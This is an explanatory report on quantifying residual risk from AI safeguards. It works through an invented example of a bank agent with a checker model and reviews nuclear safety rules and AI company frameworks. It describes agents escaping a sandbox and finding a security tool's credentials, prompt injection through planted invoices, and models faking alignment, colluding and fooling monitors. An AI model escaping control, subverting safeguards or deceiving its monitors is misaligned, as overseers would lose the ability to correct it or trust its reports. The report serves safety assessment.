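A shared contractor can be a common cause of failure across otherwise unrelated companies. If a contractor ran several developers' tests from one template, a single mistake in that template could open all the tests to the internet. Kovacs' report establishes that Anthropic and Meta shared a contractor, but not that the same mistake caused both breaches, so the breaches may have had different immediate causes.

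OpenAI and Anthropic also shared a weakness that changing contractors would not fix. Thezvi points out that both left models unsupervised with their safeguards lowered, and that neither had first asked its models to try to break out of the sandbox. Such a trial might have exposed Anthropic's open connection before the real tests began. At OpenAI, it could have revealed the weaknesses in the package service while someone was watching.

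## Estimating residual risk when the evidence is thin

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. Passed tests are often the main evidence that a safeguard works, and an assessor has to decide how low a failure probability they support. An invented example shows how the estimate changes as the assessor allows for more possible problems.

A bank lets an AI agent pay bills from customers' accounts. About 1,000 times a year, thieves trick the agent into preparing a payment to them by planting false instructions in the invoices and emails it reads. Each payment would cost £20,000, so the inherent risk is £20 million a year. A second AI model, the checker, compares every payment with what the customer asked for before the money leaves, and blocks the payment if the two don't match. The supplier claims that the checker misses one theft in 10,000,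 which would leave a residual risk of £2,000 a year.

### What a run of passed tests shows

Suppose the bank stages 300 thefts and the checker blocks them all. If the tests are independent and the checker misses each theft with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That is about 5 per cent when p is 0.01, and less when p is higher. The bank can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is no higher than about 1 per cent. For any large number of tests n with no failures, this upper bound is close to 3/n. To show with the same confidence that p is no higher than one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 tests with no failures.

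| True failure probability | Chance of passing 300 tests | Chance of passing 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 74% |

The 300 tests hardly distinguish a checker that meets the supplier's claim from one that is ten times worse, since both would probably pass. The longer test may not confirm the claim even if it is true. A checker that only just meets the claim has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 30,000 tests. One failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need about 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

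A 95 per cent confidence bound is not the same as a 95 per cent probability that p is below the bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that, to get a probability, the assessor has to first judge which values of p are likely and then update that judgment with the test results. If the bank starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, 300 passes give nearly the same answer, a 95 per cent probability that p is below 1 per cent. Good evidence about how the supplier built the checker could justify a lower figure, but the bank would then be relying on that evidence as well as on the tests.

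Ordinary use produces evidence too slowly to replace testing. At 1,000 demands a year, the checker would have to run for 30 years without a failure to support the supplier's claim. The Therac-25's fault tree included a probability of 10^-11. If that was a probability per treatment, supporting it would have taken about 300 billion treatments without a failure.

### Attackers, similar tests and new versions

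The 3/n bound assumes that each test case is as likely to come up in testing as in operation (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). The bank could meet this condition if thefts happened at random, the way a fuel gauge sticks, but thieves choose their methods and change them when the checker blocks a payment.

Suppose the checker misses only one kind of disguise, which makes up one in 1,000 of the staged thefts. A thief who tries disguises at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts and can then use it every time. For that thief, p has risen from 0.001 to 1, although the checker hasn't changed. The Clymer safety case avoids this problem by measuring how long evasion takes instead of counting blocked attacks.

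The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Many AI tests are variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one version will often handle the rest. Salako and Zhao represent this with a second quantity, λ, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of passing n tests is then:

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]^(n − 1)

If λ equals p, the tests are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If λ is 1, it reduces to 1 − p, and 300 passes provide no more evidence than one. A checker with p = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, whose failures come in long runs, has a 73 per cent chance of passing 300 tests, compared with 5 per cent if the tests were independent. The bank would need nearly 3,000 passes to get the 1 per cent bound that 300 independent tests would give.

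Assessors rarely know λ. Salako and Zhao ask them to state how confident they are that the results are independent, then calculate the least favourable conclusion consistent with that doubt. They applied the method to a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

Finally, the bound applies only to the version that the bank tested. Suppose the checker fails a test and the supplier corrects the fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair made no difference than to discard the old results and start counting again.

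How much this matters depends on when the failure happens. To support a 1 per cent bound with one failure, the bank needs about 473 tests. If the checker failed on its 50th test, the bank has to run 423 more if it keeps the record, or 300 if it starts again. If the checker failed on its 300th test, keeping the record requires only 173 more, so starting again is the stricter choice. Neither method is safe if the repair made the checker worse. A new version of the agent can also invalidate the results, even if the checker hasn't changed, because the agent's fraudulent payments may be harder to recognise.

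### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that the supplier runs 30,000 tests, the checker passes them all, and the bank accepts a p of one in 10,000. That figure still depends on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

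P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if it is. The reader's overall estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

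For the bank, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and that, if it is wrong, the checker would miss one theft in five. The total failure probability is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.0101. The residual risk is therefore about £202,000 a year instead of £2,000, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the supplier made the checker perfect whenever the argument held, the bank would save less than £2,000 a year.

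More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much either. A checker that missed one staged theft in five would almost certainly have failed within the first 30 tests. The remaining doubt must therefore be about something the tests can't show, such as whether real thefts resemble the staged ones.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain an error. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The bank's argument could fail in similar ways. Its theory that a fraudulent payment always differs from the customer's instructions may be wrong, its model, the set of staged thefts, may leave out an important kind of theft, and a scoring error could count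 a missed theft as blocked.

Serious mistakes in arguments are not rare, though their frequency is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involve a dose error.

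The safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, is an extreme example of the problem. Physicists had estimated that the chance of it producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. Their calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed any other outcome. Correcting the flaw lowered the estimate to less than one in a trillion per year, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would be harmless.

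Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall very little and rise a great deal. They also agree that their own argument could be wrong. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance of that, a reader should still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

They propose supporting the conclusion with a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. For example, the bank could examine every payment that customers later dispute, which tests the checker against real thieves. If this second argument had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both were wrong would fall to 0.5 per cent and the total failure probability to about 0.0011. Residual risk would fall from £202,000 to about £22,000 a year without any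 change to the checker.

### Adding a second safeguard

Suppose the bank has only the first argument and puts the checker's failure probability at 0.01. It adds a phone call in which the customer confirms each payment, and the call fails to stop one theft in ten. If the checker and the call failed independently, both would fail on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands.

But a thief who has taken over a customer's email and phone can defeat both. The false instructions appear to come from the customer, so the checker finds that they match the payment, and the thief then answers the call. Suppose that this happens in 0.5 per cent of attempted thefts. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives a bound for such cases:

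joint failure probability ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the separate failure probabilities)

Here γ is the probability of the common-cause event, and the separate probabilities apply when that event doesn't happen. For the bank, the bound is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001, or about 0.6 per cent. This is six times the figure for independent safeguards, and five-sixths of it comes from the common cause.

The bound also shows when adding safeguards stops helping. A third safeguard that failed one time in ten would lower the total only from 0.6 to 0.51 per cent. If the bank's target were 0.1 per cent, it could not meet it by adding more safeguards as long as the same event could defeat them all. It would have to lower γ, for example by confirming large payments in person.

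Even if the assessor knows nothing about how two safeguards depend on each other, they cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one fails. If their failure probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1, the probability of joint failure is therefore at most 1 per cent, ten times the 0.1 per cent for independent failures. By Eslamimehr's formula for two safeguards, a modest correlation of about 0.17 between their failures is enough to raise the joint probability to 0.6 per cent.

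Engineers often describe the same problem with a beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also affects its duplicate. For two identical components with failure probability p, the joint failure probability is about βp + [(1 − β)p]². The two identical switches described earlier had a beta factor of 0.1. A single beta factor fits the checker and the phone call less well because their failure probabilities are so different. The common cause accounts for about a third of the checker's failures but only about a twentieth of the phone call's.

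### Measuring reliance on one safeguard

Risk achievement worth, a measure from nuclear safety analysis, shows how much depends on one safeguard. It is the risk with the safeguard removed, divided by the risk with it in place. For a single safeguard, the ratio is 1 / [(1 − c) + c × p].

| The bank's safeguards | Residual risk a year | Risk achievement worth of the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker with p = 0.0001, as the supplier claims | £2,000 | 10,000 |
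| Checker with p = 0.01 | £200,000 | 100 |
| The same checker, covering 90% of thefts | £2.18 million | About 9 |
| Checker with p = 0.01 and full coverage, plus phone call | £120,000 | About 17 |

A value of 100 means that losing the checker would multiply the risk by 100. Adding the phone call lowers the checker's value to 17, because the call would still stop most thefts if the checker failed. Losing the phone call would multiply the risk by only about 2.5.

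A low risk achievement worth can mean that the risk is already high with the safeguard working. If the checker covers only 90 per cent of thefts, for example, its risk achievement worth falls to 9. An assessor should therefore read the measure alongside the residual risk itself. A better safeguard also scores higher, so a high value is not a reason to weaken it. A high value shows where an undetected failure would do the most damage, and so where inspections and better evidence are most useful, but it does not show how likely that failure is.

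### SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

The bank at least knows roughly how many thefts to expect. For most AI risks, the demand rate and severity are uncertain too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate both for cyberattacks. The work came from SaferAI, a research organisation, with contributors from several others.

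Each of the nine models combines a type of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to top-level state operations stealing secrets. Two cover ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, one for attacks on small firms and one for attacks on large firms. Expected damage in each scenario is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

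Murray and colleagues first used past incidents and expert review to estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They then estimated how the quantities would change as AI improved. They measured AI's ability with two sets of tests, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 cybersecurity tasks. Somebody had to judge, for example, how many more attackers there would be once AI could solve a certain task.

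Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgments for ransomware attacks on small firms. Each gave a best guess, a range and a confidence level, discussed the results with the others, and then revised the estimates. That one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts. A human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

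The researchers linked the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect the probability of others. The AI's test score affects the number of attackers, the damage they do and their chance of completing each step of an attack. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the network multiplies together the chances of completing each step, given that the previous one succeeded. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a distribution of possible damage.

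In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional increase was in email fraud by amateurs. Expected damage rose further when the researchers assumed that AI could solve every task in both sets. None of the four quantities explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The language model's reasoning was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Its ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the worst outcomes from the average. Part of the fall may therefore come from the estimation method.

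The scenario assessed by both human experts and a language model gives the best indication of the uncertainty. The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. Combined, these differences could make the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the language model's. The human experts disagreed with one another, and some gave narrow ranges even when their answers were far from the group's average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

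The models leave out AI developers' safeguards and any new defences the targets might adopt. They assume attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have defeated the safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. The results are therefore closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. The researchers suggest that a later version could multiply the results by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. They left this factor out because determined attackers could still get past most safeguards.

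That factor should apply only to the damage that AI adds. Suppose a type of attack causes £10 million of damage a year without AI and £30 million with unrestricted AI, and safeguards leave 30 per cent of attackers with access. Expected damage is £10 million + (0.3 × £20 million) = £16 million. Multiplying the whole £30 million by 0.3 would give £9 million, which is less than the damage without AI. The access factor also depends on coverage and failure probability, so it would be as hard to estimate as the checker's.

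### Which alignment techniques fail together

OpenAI calls alignment the primary safeguard, and developers hope to strengthen it by combining several techniques. Dung and Mai argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that how much this helps depends on which techniques share weaknesses, and that researchers should study the question.

They compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing:

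- Developers are unwilling to pay for safety in money or lost performance.
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

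| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
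| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five of the seven failure modes, so a developer who used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, but both could fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations, as could every other technique except Scientist AI.

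The counts can't replace γ in the common-cause formula because they record only whether Dung and Mai think a weakness applies, not how likely or serious it is. For example, Scientist AI's one definite weakness is that it would probably perform worse than other systems. Developers might therefore not use it at all, in which case it would have no coverage.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say that neither list is complete. They based it on theory and published research, not on measurements of techniques failing together, and they left out monitoring and safety testing. Some of their judgments are also inconsistent. For example, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both. Their comparison is most useful as a list of dependencies to test before multiplying failure probabilities.

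### The case against numerical estimates

Leveson's objection to assigning probabilities to software flaws, made about the Therac-25, applies at least as strongly to AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with advanced AI because its behaviour is so uncertain. They also criticise AI safety cases that rest mainly on the developer's failure to find problems before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because the test aircraft didn't crash. The bank's 300 passed tests are the weaker kind of evidence, because they show only that testing found no failures.

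Numbers can also mislead. The supplier's figure of one in 10,000 looks like a measurement, but it depends on assumptions about thieves that nobody has checked. Adding detail doesn't always help. If a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent, and that figure is wrong if the claims aren't independent.

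The main reply is that somebody has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed expert probabilities, and that they can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself a choice. It points out that engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on for the space shuttle *Challenger*. A bank that refuses to estimate p still has to decide whether to switch on the agent, and switching it on implies that somebody considers the risk low enough.

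Numerical estimates also make mistakes easier to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If damage does not rise, the model clearly needs correcting, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to prove wrong. Numbers also let experts see which assumption they disagree about.

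The objections are strongest against using a single low number to justify a release. The bank has no good grounds for telling its customers that the residual risk is £2,000 a year. But in the same calculation, doubt about the argument contributed about a hundred times as much to the risk as the failures the supplier had measured. That comparison would hold even if the invented figures were far off. If the chance of a wrong argument were 1 per cent instead of 5, the doubt would still contribute about 20 times as much. The bank can therefore use the estimate to decide what to investigate next, even if it doesn't trust the total.

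Whether to switch on the agent is a different decision, because it depends on the total. In safety engineering, according to Feakins and colleagues, a named risk owner usually decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. At the bank, that person should see both the £202,000 estimate and the supplier's £2,000 estimate, with the assumptions that explain the difference.

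## What safety rules require when one safeguard carries the risk

The bank's risk owner may rely on one checker to control nearly all the risk. Reactor operators and chemical companies have less freedom, as do aircraft designers, who may not let any single failure cause a catastrophe. AI companies are closer to the bank's position, because the main laws and policies require them to judge the residual risk but don't limit how much that judgment may depend on one safeguard.

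### Nuclear reactors and the single-failure criterion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a reactor's safety systems to work even if one of their components fails. Its General Design Criteria define a single failure as an event that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. If one event disables several components, that counts as a single failure. For emergency cooling, the designer must assume that such a failure happens when the plant has also lost its outside power supply.

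The designer doesn't have to estimate how likely the failure is. A pump that fails once in 100,000 demands needs a back-up just as much as one that fails once in 100, so a very low failure probability doesn't justify relying on a single pump. The criteria also require the minimum back-up to stay in place when one channel of the protection system is out of service for maintenance, unless the operator can otherwise show that the system is reliable enough. At Buncefield, by contrast, Tank 912 stayed in use for three months without a working switch.

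The criterion gives less protection against shared causes that the designer hasn't thought of. In February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey received an automatic signal to shut down, and neither of its two shutdown breakers opened, although either would have been enough. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that both breakers had also failed three days earlier, when a manual shutdown hid the fault. The breakers were the same type, and the plant had maintained both badly. In 1984 the commission required reactors to have extra equipment for such failures, independent of the ordinary shutdown system and different from it in design.

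### Limits on credit in the process industries

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, limits how much risk reduction an analyst may attribute to a safeguard. An ordinary control system counts for at most a tenfold reduction, unless the company builds it to the stricter standard for safety systems. If the control system started the dangerous sequence, the analyst may count at most one protective function within it, and only if that function is independent of the part that failed.

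Suppose a plant needs a thousandfold reduction in risk, and its records show that the control system stopped 999 of every 1,000 dangerous events. The engineers may still claim only a tenfold reduction from that system. They have to get the remaining factor of 100 elsewhere, for example from a separate SIL 2 system. The cap has the same effect as assuming a one-in-ten chance that the control system doesn't work at all, so the engineers don't have to estimate this kind of doubt themselves, as the bank did.

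Designers can claim more risk reduction for dedicated safety systems, but those systems have to meet stricter design rules. A SIL 3 system generally has to keep working after one hardware fault, and a SIL 4 system after two. If these systems would need to reduce risk more than 10,000-fold, the designers must reconsider the process and look for ways to make it need less protection.

### Goldsboro and the criteria for nuclear weapons

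On the night of 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew. One bomb fell freely into a field. The other came down by parachute and went through several of its arming steps, but did not explode.

People still disagree about how close the bomb came to a nuclear explosion. The Air Force said at the time that there had been no danger of one. The physicist Ralph Lapp later wrote that five of the bomb's six safeguards had failed. Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, corrected Lapp's account in a 1969 memo. He counted four safeguards. One gave no protection in the air, and two others were useless once the aircraft broke up. That left a single low-voltage switch, which Jones thought an electrical short during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed.

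The switch worked, which gives the Air Force's view some support. But at 95 per cent confidence, one success on one demand rules out only failure probabilities above 0.95. The number of safeguards on paper was no better guide to the risk, because a common cause, the break-up, defeated two of them at once.

In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near the Thule air base in Greenland, with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Two months later Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's committee on nuclear weapons, set numerical limits for premature detonation. The probability must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

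Verifying the one-in-a-million limit by crashing weapons would take about three million crashes without a detonation, which nobody could do, so Sandia's engineers made the weapons' safety depend on a few parts that behave predictably. Two switches of different design, called strong links, isolate the firing circuit. One closes only when it receives a coded signal that somebody intends to use the weapon, and the other closes only when the weapon follows its expected flight. Another part, called a weak link, is meant to fail early in a fire and disable the weapon before the heat can defeat the strong links. If each strong link failed in one accident in 1,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one accident in a million, which would just meet the limit.

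Walske's criteria limit the outcome and leave the number of safeguards to the engineers. A single safeguard would satisfy the criteria if someone could prove it was good enough.

### What AI laws and company policies require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must reduce each risk through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards against what it cannot eliminate, and inform or train the people who will use the system. The residual risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but the Act gives no measure of acceptability. For most of these systems, the provider checks its own compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws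 already cover.

Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, the company sets its own risk tiers, allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and explains to the EU's AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets this code and California's SB 53. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets company policy for the most serious risks. Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added guidelines for training runs.

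| Rule | Who judges the residual risk | Criterion | Dependence on one safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The provider | Acceptable for each hazard and overall | No limit |
| EU code of practice | The company, which reports to the AI Office | Acceptable under its own tiers, with a safety margin | No limit, but the company must describe its safeguards' limitations |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | An internal advisory group assesses it and leadership decides | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No limit, but an internal report matches each route to its safeguards |
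| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI, with advice from the same group and outside experts | Within acceptable levels, with safety margins | No limit, but OpenAI records what could invalidate its justification |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | A written assessment of overall risk, with no numerical limit | No limit, but its reports explain how the safeguards work together |
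| OpenAI, safety-case guidelines | Three senior managers | A structured, evidence-based argument about risk | Expects alignment training, containment and monitoring together |

OpenAI's two frameworks give numbers for the severity of harm but not for its acceptable frequency, while HSE's matrix for fuel depots gives both. The Preparedness Framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion.

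Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how effective each safeguard has to be. This list of routes to harm is useful to an assessor, but safeguards that each meet their threshold could still share a weakness. For example, the framework recognises that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitors could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

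OpenAI also writes the rules it applies. Its framework called for halting further development of any model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because the rules no longer fitted the systems it was building. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework a month earlier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, two days before the release began. The new safeguards may have justified the release, but the people who judged them sufficient worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

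The September guidelines give more detail about how to make such a decision. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, summarises them. Staff record their dissent by imagining in advance how the run could go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist all have to approve it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds some of the technical measures:

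- Teams use partly trained models to attack the sandbox and every service a model could reach during training.
- The systems that grade a model's work cannot see its reasoning, so training doesn't teach it to disguise that reasoning.
- Storage that nobody can alter afterwards holds the agents' transcripts.
- A live monitor can alert staff and pause a run automatically.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". By November, however, it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI said it combined safeguards to "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". It relies on different safeguards at each stage, and relies more on sandboxes and monitors during training, when it can't yet count on alignment. An assessor should therefore count only the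 safeguards that the company is prepared to rely on at that stage.

Outside scrutiny is increasing too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
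- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are not independent, because if the last is false, detecting no attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

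### Criticism from SaferAI and MIRI researchers

Researchers at SaferAI scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries (Stelling and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or said at what level of capability they would pause development. Several have since changed their frameworks, so the scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

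*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a broader criticism. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for MIRI, but the views are their own. They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025 and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept or planned to estimate that risk numerically. They argue that companies list the dangers they can foresee and treat all others as negligible, while established industries assume they have missed some and allow for them.

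In its framework, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of the chain of thought as the only safeguard against models that deceive their developers. A higher capability level was supposed to mark when monitoring would no longer be enough. Collman and colleagues ask how the company would know that a model had reached that level, since a model able to fool the monitor might also hide its ability to do so.

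Some of the criticism is out of date. OpenAI now has to assess residual risk before it deploys a highly capable model, which its 2023 framework did not clearly require. The critics also wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or minutes of release. FAR.AI later tested four models and found no universal jailbreak for two of them. But OpenAI's current frameworks still don't specify how much residual risk is too much.

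In its September guidelines, OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. That is a good reason for wide ranges and large margins, but a weaker one for publishing no estimate, because without an estimate outsiders can't tell how wide the company thinks the range is. Collman and colleagues accept that people would dispute any published figure, and they regard those disputes as much of the value of publishing it.

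### When more safeguards make things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices add parts that can interact in unexpected ways. The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit had zirconium plates, added late in its construction as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. AI monitors can create similar problems. During the Hugging Face incident, agents found stored credentials that belonged to OpenAI's security tool.

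The political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument to organisations. The bomber that crashed near Thule was there to watch an early-warning radar station, as a back-up in case the station lost contact. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan pointed out that the back-up could itself have caused a false warning, because a nuclear explosion near the station might have looked like a Soviet attack.

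In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he added that people may take less care when they know that others are also on guard. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10 per cent of dangerous training runs. Two such reviewers, working independently, would together miss 1 per cent. If each relaxed because of the other and missed 35 per cent, together they would miss about 12 per cent, which is more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. OpenAI's three approvers could have this problem, and so could the larger group of veto holders that thezvi would prefer. Giving each approver a separate question would make it harder for them to rely on one another.

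Sagan also warned that organisations may use extra protection as a reason to take more risk, which raises the demand rate. A second safeguard can hide faults in the first, as the Therac-20's fuses did until somebody asked why they kept blowing.

These objections apply most strongly when a company adds safeguards without checking how they interact. They don't show that one safeguard is usually better. At Salem, two breakers failed together, and the remedy was different equipment that cost more but did not share their weakness.

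### When one strong safeguard may be better

A second safeguard is worth adding if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Suppose that D demands a year reach a safeguard with failure probability p. A second, independent safeguard has failure probability q and causes s accidents a year by itself. The two together are safer than one if:

s < D × p × (1 − q)

If a safeguard faces ten demands a year and fails on 1% of them (p = 0.01), there are 0.1 accidents a year. A second safeguard that fails in a tenth of those cases (q = 0.1) prevents 0.09 accidents a year, so it is worth having even if it causes an accident once in 500 years (s = 0.002). But if p is 0.0001, the first safeguard alone allows only 0.001 accidents a year, and adding the second would more than double the rate, to 0.0021.

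The second case supports relying on one safeguard only if its p really is that low. If the safety argument is as doubtful as in the bank example, the overall p returns to about 0.01 and the second safeguard is worthwhile again. A single safeguard is therefore easiest to defend when direct inspection can remove most of this doubt. It should cover every route, and the dangerous activity should stop if the safeguard fails.

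OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for stopping its research models, has some of these features. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer. Once somebody decides to stop a task, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, no model covered by this rule can run until Control Room is working again. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, which directly tests coverage.

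A second stop system might add little here except complexity, but Control Room only carries out the decision to stop. If the monitor misses an escape, Control Room will keep giving permission, so the two together can't be more reliable than the monitor. Thirty-five seconds may also be too long for some cyberattacks.

### Steps for an assessor

The assessor can start by recalculating the risk with the main safeguard removed. Nuclear analysts do this to calculate risk achievement worth, and applying the method to AI is an inference from their practice. In the earlier monitoring example, removing the monitor would multiply the harm by 20 if the assessor counted only its detection rate, but by 2.6 after allowing for human error, fast harm and unmonitored runs.

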